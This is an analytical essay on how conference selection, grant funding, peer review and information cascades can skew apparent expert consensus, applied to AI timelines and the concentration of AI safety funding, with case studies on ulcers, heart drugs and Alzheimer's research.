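Conference organisers decide whom to invite or which abstracts to accept, and who gives a keynote lecture or presents a poster in the corridor. The programme also affects who meets whom, and some of those conversations lead to joint papers, jobs and invitations to the next meeting. Attendees form their impression of what everyone in the field thinks from the people they happened to hear.

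Small biases at each stage of choosing conference speakers add up. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a specialty doubt its timeline, and doubters are three quarters as likely as their colleagues to be invited to a conference. Among those invited, doubters are three quarters as likely to get a talk, and among speakers, three quarters as likely to get a place in the main hall. Doubters will then make up 33% of those invited, 27% of speakers and 22% of main-hall speakers. Someone who judges opinion by the main hall will think doubt is about half as common as it is, even though no organiser meant to exclude anyone. If some doubters wait for others to speak first, as in Granovetter's model, hearing fewer doubters speak may keep them quiet too.

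### What a missed meeting costs

In August 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already complete, so de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, could follow papers that had been accepted for the meeting but not presented there. They compared how these papers fared with how papers from the 2009–2011 meetings fared, then subtracted the equivalent change at a similar conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every year.

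Cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited within four years by about 5.7 percentage points. Only 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting were cited in that time, so the meeting would have raised the chance by about 40% in relative terms. The drop was larger, about nine points, when de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same author. When they used only closely matched papers, these estimates were similar in size but no longer statistically significant, so the exact effect is uncertain.

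The losses were clearest for less established authors, who seem to have missed comments and encouragement that would have improved their papers. Better-known authors mainly lost citations from people in their own session. *Lost in the Storm*, a companion study described by the University of Kent, used the publications of 17,468 academics to examine collaboration. De Leon and McQuillin report that participants became 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant, and that new collaborations formed more within existing cliques.

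Unlike the political scientists, a dissenter whom organisers exclude misses a meeting that everyone else still attends. This could make exclusion more harmful, since rivals gain the contacts that the dissenter loses. The political scientists also received a printed programme that listed one another's papers, but an excluded dissenter's paper would not be listed. However, colleagues who attend may pass on the dissenter's arguments. The study does suggest that exclusion would hurt an unknown skeptic more than a famous one, but it covers a single discipline and a meeting of about 3,000 presenters. A workshop of 60 people may work differently.

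### Two conferences in one poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 poll showing how much an apparent consensus can depend on which meeting is polled. The poll asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

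| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences held together, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
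| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI attendees supplied 42% of the replies, which helps explain why the overall median is 2040 although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Citing 2040 as the view of experts therefore relies heavily on replies from one gathering in Oxford.

The groups differed much more about what would happen after machines reached the defined level. Respondents gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. The median was 90% among AGI attendees, 60% at the philosophy conference, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited authors. A student who learned about AI only at the AGI meeting would therefore have had an unusual idea of what the wider field expected.

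None of this shows that either conference put pressure on anyone, because people who already expect AGI are more likely to attend a conference about it. Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI attendees as committed to making general intelligence the goal of research again, and many at the philosophy conference as critical of claims that progress would be easy. Given that contrast, the eight-year gap between their medians is smaller than one might expect. Some of the gap could be due to chance, as the samples were small and individual answers varied widely.

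The response rates create another problem. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences they polled, and they announced the poll at the AGI meeting, so those attendees knew who was asking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and a longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected a later date, but they were too few to rule it out. Dreyfus's refusal also shows how a survey of a field can leave out a skeptic without anyone suppressing him.

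### The rejected ulcer abstract

People often cite Barry Marshall as an example of a dissenter whom a conference wrongly turned away. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on acid. Marshall, a trainee physician in Perth, and the pathologist Robin Warren thought a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia refused Marshall's abstract for its annual conference, but he and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium was responsible. In slides on the Nobel Prize website (2018), Marshall attributes the rejection of the work to results "outside the current paradigm". Weintraub (2010) tells the story as one of a medical elite that did not want to hear it was wrong, in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

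The journals treated Marshall better than the legend suggests. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that he and Warren finished their study of 100 patients in May 1982. *The Lancet* printed their two letters on the preliminary results in June 1983 and the full paper in June 1984, five months after they submitted it. The editor wanted to publish the paper but struggled to find reviewers who agreed that it was important. An editorial in the same issue called the work "very important indeed" if the bacteria turned out to be the cause. Colleagues at two hospitals helped Marshall with the research. By 1994, ten years after the full paper, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health was recommending antibiotics for ulcers, which was a long wait for patients but fairly quick for reversing a standard account of a common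 disease.

There were also good reasons for doubt. *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) reported bacteria in 58 patients but cultures from only 11, and concluded that the bacteria "may be an important factor". They might have been colonising tissue that was already damaged. According to Science-Based Medicine, treatments that neutralised or reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, although the ulcers typically returned when treatment stopped.

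Marshall later swallowed a culture of the bacteria himself. Weintraub's title says this gave him an ulcer, but the biopsy that Van Der Weyden and colleagues describe showed severe gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The result was good evidence that the bacteria could cause gastritis, but the link from gastritis to ulcers still had to be proved.

Both sides stereotyped each other. Walter Peterson, one of the doubters, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

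Applying Martin's test to the abstract would require the other submissions from that year and the organisers' reasons for rejecting it. Marshall kept finding posts and collaborators, so the evidence for direct suppression is weak. Indirect suppression is more plausible, since reviewers who had spent their careers studying stomach acid may have held a rival explanation to a higher standard. *The Lancet* had trouble finding favourable reviewers, which fits indirect suppression and honest doubt equally well.

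John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success. Science-Based Medicine recounts that an American journal rejected his paper in 1966. The following year he proposed that a state hospital treat 50 patients with his mixture and 50 conventionally, but the authorities refused. In 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine and advertising his method.

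His critics had a point, because he could not say which organism he was treating. A regulator would probably also have fined a doctor with orthodox views for selling an unapproved drug, so on Martin's test the fine alone is weak evidence of suppression. The refusal to test the treatment is more troubling, because a trial could have shown whether he was right, though the account comes from sympathetic biographers.

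Neither man's story shows how often conferences reject correct ideas. People retell these stories because the dissenters were right, and hardly anyone checks the other abstracts that organisers turned down.

### AI safety's substitutes for conferences

The AI safety community relies less than most fields on conferences and journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers often publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a forum associated with the rationalist movement, which tries to improve human reasoning. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety, so it has ties to the community it is criticising.

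The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits members only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing ones. Its moderators say that a job in AI alignment is not enough. One suggested route is to post a lot of excellent alignment research on LessWrong. Much work also passes through private messages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

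Defenders of this system emphasise speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. On the forums, informed readers can discuss work in detail within days. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers generally now share papers online before a conference has accepted them, so AI safety is not unusual in this respect.

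Safety researchers who avoid mainstream venues get less scrutiny from people who don't already share their community's assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided these venues. Some replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. An outside reviewer might have caught the duplication early.

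The problem may be worse for timelines. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, notes that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. A short timeline can therefore be a reason to skip the review that might have corrected it. But ordinary machine learning reviewers have no special skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, and a well-read forum may produce better objections.

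The Alignment Forum's membership rule is not direct suppression, because it penalises nobody for a particular view and people outside the forum can publish elsewhere. It could become indirect suppression if members found work more trustworthy when they agreed with its conclusions. Martin's test would be to compare how often members admit skeptics and non-skeptics whose work is equally good.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, OpenAI held claims to different standards depending on their conclusions. But this is one person's account, and it concerns the benefits and harms of AI, not when it will arrive.

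### Critics outside the AI mainstream

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe feeling like outsiders in mainstream computer science. All three are graduate students who study the social harms of AI. They recorded 16 hours of their own discussions over six months and turned recurring themes into three short narratives. In one, they questioned whether researchers should build certain computer vision tools that armies and police could use. Senior colleagues encouraged them to build more ethical versions, and some warned them about becoming "merely" the "ethics person". They felt their colleagues cared about them, but they worried about seeming naive. They found it much easier to speak in a reading group based in Stanford's education school, where people from several disciplines took time to explain their assumptions.

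These experiences resemble indirect suppression. The students do not describe being punished for any particular statement, but they thought a career in computer science would be easier if they gave up the questions they cared about. It is hard to know how far their account generalises, because they analysed their own experiences and their colleagues did not give their side. The mentors' advice may also have been accurate about the job market, in which case they were passing on a pressure they had not created.

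The students' complaint is about which questions count as legitimate AI research, and they don't discuss when AGI will arrive. A conference on AI, ethics and society run by two of the main professional bodies in computing accepted their paper. That is evidence against complete exclusion, though the students might reply that they would expect the mainstream to send them to a separate ethics conference.

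## Pressure on dissenters through grants

Scientists can still put a paper online if a conference rejects the abstract, but they may never do the research if their grant application fails. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down. Funders therefore have a lot of power over dissenters, but they also turn down most people who agree with them. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, was supporting fewer than one in six applications at the time.

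### Refusal, avoidance and selection

Grants can narrow the range of opinion in a specialty through refusal, avoidance or selection. In refusal, a funder turns down dissenters because they dissent. In avoidance, researchers stay away from topics or conclusions they think the funder dislikes, though they may be wrong about what it dislikes, and it may never have refused anyone. In selection, a funder backs the people it finds convincing. Those people stay and train students while others gradually leave, so the make-up of the field shifts even though nobody has changed their mind or kept quiet.

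Refusal, avoidance and selection leave different evidence. If funders refuse dissenting proposals, those proposals should be funded less often than equally good ones with other conclusions. If dissenters avoid writing such proposals, there are no rejections to compare, so the evidence has to come from what researchers say about their choices. If dissenters leave the field, researchers would have to track the people who left, because a survey of those who remain would find sincere agreement.

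Refusing a grant is the hardest form of pressure to prove in a single case, because applications fail for many ordinary reasons. Besides the double standard test, Martin (1998) suggests in *Advice for dissident scholars* looking for patterns across many people, such as the repeated attacks on expert critics of pesticides, nuclear power and water fluoridation.

Researchers may also avoid a topic because of pressure from an employer rather than a funder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through draft papers for anything unflattering to the company. The employee said researchers who expected trouble getting a paper cleared wondered why they should spend months on it, and some never started, so a count of blocked papers would leave out the work they avoided.

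### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how money can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. Its main case is a class of heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks, so cardiologists in the late 1970s hoped that drugs to steady the heart would prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that these drugs could sometimes make the heartbeat worse and endanger the patient. His group tested drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, were more enthusiastic and measured whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

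Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. Morganroth's views did not change when the money arrived, but it let him do far more research, and he went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. His method gradually became standard in the field, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The lowest estimates of the number of people the drugs killed are in the tens of thousands.

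When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They did not attack him or try to stop him from publishing. For most of the field, though, they only had to find people who already used the convenient method and help them do more of it.

Holman and Bruner wanted to rule out that the money had unconsciously swayed the researchers, so they simulated a community whose members ignore it. Twenty researchers choose repeatedly between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. In each round, everyone tests the treatment they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Researchers define success in slightly different ways, so each has a personal success rate for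 each treatment, scattered around the true one. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make that treatment look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer learns their methods from an existing researcher $k$ with probability

$$P(\text{learns from } k) = \frac{E_k}{\sum_{n} E_n}$$

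where $E_k$ is the number of trials that $k$ runs per round and the sum covers everyone except the newcomer. Suppose the other 19 researchers each run 75 trials. Each then has a 5.3% chance of training the newcomer. If the company pays one of them to run another 100, that researcher's chance rises to 11.5%. The company's favourites therefore influence their colleagues today, because they produce more data, and the field tomorrow, because they train more of it.

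Even modest company funding made the simulated community noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The money did no harm when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company had nothing to select. Variety of method, usually a healthy sign in a science, made the company's influence possible. It also led some communities to settle on the worse treatment without any company involved, because too many members happened to have methods that favoured it.

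In the most surprising result, a public funder with no stake in the answer made the bias worse if it supported the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped make them productive. The funder helped only if it ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants. Something similar may have happened in cardiology, where many of the industry-funded researchers also held NIH grants.

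In the model, every round brings fresh evidence about which treatment works, whereas forecasters of a distant technology may wait years for any. New evidence would therefore do less to correct a biased selection of forecasters. But the company in the model wants a particular answer, while a charitable foundation presumably wants the right one. Selection spreads the favoured view whether it is true or false, so a foundation that is good at recognising careful forecasters will improve the field.

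### Five rounds of renewals

Suppose a specialty has 100 researchers. Half expect its technology to arrive early, and the other half expect it to arrive late. They all depend on one funder, which finds the case for early arrival more convincing. In each round, it renews the grants of 90% of the researchers who expect early arrival and 60% of those who expect late arrival. Researchers who lose their grants leave the specialty, and nobody changes their mind. All the numbers are invented.

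| Round | Expect early arrival | Expect late arrival | Share expecting early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 18 | 69% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 10.8 | 77% |
| 4 | 32.8 | 6.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.9 | 88% |

After five rounds, about 88% of the remaining researchers expect early arrival. Yet in every round the funder has supported more than half of the researchers who expect late arrival, and its staff could truthfully say that they have no rule against funding them.

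New recruits slow this down but don't prevent it. If the specialty replaces everyone who leaves and half of the recruits expect early arrival, the share of members who expect it reaches 73% after five rounds and eventually settles at 80%. The share would go higher if recruits learned their views from the people already there, as newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model learn their methods.

The gap between 90% and 60% could reflect bias, but it could equally mean that the researchers who expected late arrival wrote worse proposals, or proposed work that the funder sensibly thought less urgent. The table would also look the same if the funder had refused no one and these researchers had left at the same rate because other problems seemed more pressing to them. Telling these explanations apart would require the rejected proposals and a way of judging their quality that didn't depend on the expected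 arrival date.

### How reviewers treat work like their own

Many funders rely on researchers in the same area to judge proposals. The sociologists G. D. L. Travis and Harry Collins observed grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council, and in 1991 they described "cognitive cronyism", in which reviewers favour proposals from their own school of thought. They were less concerned about the old boys' network that critics had complained about, in which reviewers looked after friends and prestigious universities, because they thought it had little effect on the overall direction of science. A committee could include people from every kind of university and still favour one school of thought. Travis and Collins gave examples from the meetings, but these don't show how often cognitive cronyism decided a grant.

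The economist Danielle Li (2017) found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* that NIH reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. According to her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

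Good scientists get more citations, so applicants with many related reviewers may just be better. To account for this, Li used the difference between NIH committees' permanent members, who serve four-year terms and carry more weight, and their temporary members. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent ones. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

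According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of NIH-funded research by around 3%. Related reviewers were better at picking out the good projects, and the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li estimated the quality of projects, including unfunded ones, from citations to closely matching papers that applicants published too soon for the grant to have affected them.

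This is strong evidence about ordinary applications, but it is less reassuring for dissenters than it seems. Citation counts depend partly on what the rest of the field finds useful. If most of a specialty shares a mistaken assumption, papers that build on it will collect citations, while papers that attack it may not. Reviewers who backed the majority would then appear to have good judgment under Li's method.

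Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them about 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were, and applicants didn't know who was evaluating their proposals. The proposals were short first-stage submissions on a single group of diseases.

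Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is a lot when the standard deviation of scores was 1.7 points after adjusting for differences among proposals and evaluators. A little novelty raised scores, but proposals that departed furthest from existing research scored lower, by an amount comparable to the effect of closeness.

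The result on closeness looks like the opposite of Li's. This may be because NIH reviewers knew whose applications they were reading and could argue for them in a meeting, whereas the medical school's evaluators worked alone and did not see applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reports a 2016 study that fits their suggestion: the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. So sharing a subject with a reviewer can help or hurt an applicant, depending on the review procedure.

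The penalty for novelty is more relevant to dissent, but also less certain. Experimenters can randomize who reads a proposal but not how novel it is, so although Boudreau and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations, they could not exclude the possibility that very novel projects are worse on average. Novelty also differs from dissent. An unheard-of method of forecasting AGI might produce the usual date, and a skeptic might arrive at an unpopular date using a standard method.

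Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on working peer-review systems, many of them at journals and conferences. He concludes that assessments depend mainly on who the reviewers are, and that review is better at screening out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. A funder that can support only one proposal in six has to choose among good ones, where reviewers' rankings are least reliable. A shared preference could easily tip these decisions without anybody noticing it or funding bad work. But none of the experiments sorted applicants by whether they agreed with their field, so the size of any penalty for dissent is unknown.

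### What happens when a star scientist dies

If leading scientists hold back their rivals, research by those rivals should increase after the leaders die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and used an algorithm that groups papers by content to map the narrow subfields each had worked in. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

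After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never collaborated with the star published roughly 8% more on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of the newcomers came from outside the subfield, so the increase did not come mainly from rivals already working in it.

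Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking outsiders. Very few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on NIH grant committees when they died, so most had no direct control over who published or got money. It seems more likely that outsiders saw a subfield with a formidable leader and decided to work on something else, perhaps to avoid competition rather than punishment.

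The stars' allies seem to have mattered more. Outsiders were less likely to enter a subfield when the star's surviving collaborators had influence over its grants and journals, or when its members were close-knit, working together and building on the same papers. This suggests that a group can protect its position after its leader has gone. But allies were not randomly assigned to subfields, and a close-knit subfield might be harder to enter because it requires specialised knowledge.

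These results are averages for the life sciences, and an 8% increase is modest. The study also measures the direction of research, not whether anyone's beliefs were true. Even so, it is some of the best evidence available that eminent researchers can narrow a field just by being in it, because illness and accidents remove them for reasons that have little to do with whether their ideas are failing.

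### The amyloid hypothesis

One bitter dispute about scientific funding concerns Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease begins when fragments of a protein called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news outlet, that supporters of the hypothesis had held back other approaches for decades. Among the more than two dozen scientists she interviewed, those with rival ideas, such as that infections contribute to the disease, said that amyloid researchers had influenced which studies top journals published and who received grants, tenure and speaking slots. Some called these researchers a "cabal".

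Defenders of amyloid research reply that it attracted the money because it had the best evidence. John Hardy and Dennis Selkoe, two of its leading proponents, set out this evidence in a 2016 review. Rare mutations that change how the body produces amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, usually develop amyloid deposits early. A variant found in Iceland that reduces amyloid production appears to protect people who carry it. No rival hypothesis had such direct genetic evidence, so an impartial reviewer could reasonably have scored amyloid proposals higher.

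For a long time, drug trials seemed to support the critics. One treatment after another lowered amyloid or blocked its production without helping patients. Then in 2022 lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain, succeeded in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, had a similar effect in a trial of 1,736 people in 2023. American regulators gave full approval to lecanemab that year and approved donanemab in 2024. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a benefit of about half a point.

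These trials make it hard to argue that amyloid is irrelevant, but they give the hypothesis only limited support. If amyloid starts the disease, treatment should work best before symptoms appear. The first large trial of such early treatment, reported in 2023, found no benefit, but it used solanezumab, an antibody that doesn't clear existing deposits as the two successful drugs do.

Rival ideas have also had disappointing results in some trials. In 2025 researchers reported that valacyclovir, a drug for herpes infections, had not helped 120 people with early Alzheimer's who had been exposed to the virus. Later that year Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some hoped would work by reducing inflammation, had failed to slow the disease in two trials with about 3,800 participants. Amyloid researchers spent years arguing that failures like these could mean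 that the drug was wrong or came too late, and their rivals can fairly make the same argument.

None of this settles whether funders gave the rivals too little money. Even if the amyloid hypothesis is partly right and a rival is wrong, amyloid could have received too much of the money and the rival could have deserved an earlier test. Begley's witnesses provide good evidence that many people felt shut out and that their complaints followed a pattern, which Martin recommends looking for. But the witnesses' own proposals had failed, and nobody has published a comparison of how reviewers scored amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of equal quality.

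Amyloid's dominance in Alzheimer's research probably owes more to selection than to a cabal. Amyloid research had early successes in genetics, the scientists behind them trained large laboratories, and members of those laboratories later sat on grant committees. Each could have sincerely backed the proposal they thought best. If so, researchers with rival theories were right that the system was stacked against them, but wrong to blame a cabal. The field eventually broadened, and by the 2020s most Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials had targets other than amyloid.

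### How concentrated AI safety funding is

AI safety depends on a smaller circle of donors than most fields do. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Transformer, which it also funds, Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on "navigating transformative AI". By comparison, Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, counted $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI over the funder's entire history up to December 2021.

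Other donors in the field often have ties to the same movement, effective altruism (EA). A close-knit group of EA-aligned donors pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers, including a mentoring programme called MATS, whose applications grew roughly twentyfold in three years. US government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. The FTX Future Fund was a second very large donor for most of 2022, but it collapsed that November along with Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange.

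How exposed a dissenter is to pressure from funders depends on how many funders could say yes and how independently they decide, which a total in dollars doesn't show. Suppose an unorthodox project has a 30% chance with any one funder. With five funders who decide independently, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one backer. If all five rely on the same advisers and always reach the same decision, the chance is still 30%.

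Researchers can instead work at AI companies, which now do much of the safety research, although the former OpenAI employee's account suggests that this can replace one kind of avoidance with another. Universities and governments also employ critics, including Summerfield and colleagues. A skeptic who loses the support of EA donors can therefore keep working, but perhaps not where most people in the AI safety community would hear about the work.

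Grant money may have steered researchers toward mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, made a similar point more lightheartedly in 2024, noting that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. The publication Transformer reports that Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on the subject. None of this proves that the interest was misplaced, since a promising topic would attract students and funders too. But newcomers can easily assume that hundreds of researchers independently judged a crowded topic to be promising, when a few grants may have drawn them to it.

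### Cremer and Kemp

In December 2021 two young researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a critique of the field that employed them. They argued that the study of existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent ruin) relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach. This approach combined three beliefs: that humans should be free to become something more than human, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter more than almost anything else. They thought that few people held all three, and that building them into the definition of existential risk could justify dangerous policies. They wanted the field to separate the study of extinction from this ethical outlook and to make its recommendations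 more democratic.

In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp list the field's donors, including Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $14 million to Cremer's institute, and note that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's. They also write that the techno-utopian approach seems to appeal to important funders.

When the paper came out, Cremer described writing it as the most emotionally draining work either of them had done. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Some readers engaged carefully and improved the paper, while others accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Cremer said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. These scholars said privately that people who criticised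 the movement's central figures could lose their chance of EA money, including grants from Open Philanthropy.

Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was warranted, a point that summaries of the case often leave out. She did not report that any funder had refused them a grant or threatened to. The case is therefore evidence only that people urged others to avoid criticism, and they may have meant it kindly, like the mentors in Clark and colleagues' review who warn students off dangerous topics. If the fear was mistaken, senior scholars were discouraging criticism on behalf of funders who might have welcomed it. Only the funders could have corrected the fear, and they may not have known about it.

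Cremer also believed reviewers had held the paper to a much higher standard than work closer to the orthodox view. For example, she said the field had adopted some of its favourite ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Her complaint applies Martin's double standard test, and it is plausible. But Cremer and Kemp had deliberately chosen about half of their reviewers because they expected them to disagree, so they were bound to get more hostile comments than authors who show a draft to friends. Cremer also observed that the reviewers who identified most strongly with EA reacted worst, but this is based on her impression of about 20 people.

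Many members of the movement thanked them in private. Some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but did not want their names attached. That fits the account of the ten anonymous critics who wrote about EA just over a year later, and it suggests the fear extended beyond a few professors.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism (EA), replied in public within days. He had only skimmed the paper, but he said it pained him that its authors had been discouraged from publishing and had needed to worry about funding. He said he was excited to fund detailed criticism of EA and of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. He invited anyone who wanted money for such work to contact him, and promised to try to consider suggestions, or pass them to others, by the end of January.

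The offer counts against the idea that the movement's leaders would cut off anyone who criticised them, and the movement later offered prizes for criticism. But the offer was not a guarantee, because MacAskill was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, and whoever paid for the criticism would also decide which criticism was good enough. The senior scholars feared instead that the next time a critic applied for money to do ordinary research, the application would be refused with the usual explanation that other proposals were stronger.

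The paper was about ethics and method, so it barely addresses whether researchers with unpopular AI timelines had reason for the same fear, or whether Open Philanthropy's own timelines influenced its grants. A skeptic about timelines might be safer, since a funder can accept a different date more easily than an attack on its reasons for giving. But someone who expects AGI after 2070 is also implying that the funder could have delayed much of its spending.

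## Agreement that arises without pressure

The members of a specialty could agree on a timeline even if no funder, organiser or colleague ever penalised a dissenter. They may have studied the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. They may also have copied one another, or joined the specialty because they already shared its members' beliefs, and these reasons have little to do with whether the timeline is right. An anonymous survey can expose self-censorship, but it would not distinguish these explanations, because the members would be sincere in every case.

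### How an information cascade works

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier speakers and so stop adding evidence of their own. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 how rational people can follow one another into a bad choice, as Weatherall and O'Connor recount in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018).

Suppose the people at a fusion workshop take turns saying whether a commercial plant will open by 2050. Yes and no are at first equally likely to be right. Each person has made a private calculation, independent of the others, that gives the right answer two times in three. They hear earlier answers but not the calculations behind them. Everyone reasons correctly, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own calculation.

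Ada speaks first and reports her result, yes. Bruno speaks second. If his result were no, the evidence would be tied and he would say no. When he says yes, everyone can therefore infer that his calculation agreed with Ada's. Chen's calculation gives no. Each calculation doubles the odds in favour of the answer it gives, so Ada's and Bruno's results together make yes four times as likely as no, and Chen's result halves that to two to one. Chen therefore says yes, as she would have whatever her result was. Dana, the fourth speaker, learns nothing from Chen's answer and is in the same position, as is everyone after her.

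The first two speakers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two start afresh. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9+4/9}=\frac{1}{5}$$

With 100 people in the room, a majority vote based on everyone's private calculations would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Copying still makes sense for Chen, because the group's answer is right 80% of the time and her own calculation only 67%. But it hurts everyone else, because they never find out what she calculated.

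After 100 speakers have said yes, the public evidence still consists of two calculations, so people who understand what has happened should be only moderately confident. Two independent published results pointing to no would bring the odds back to even. An outsider who mistook the answers for 100 separate calculations would be almost certain of yes.

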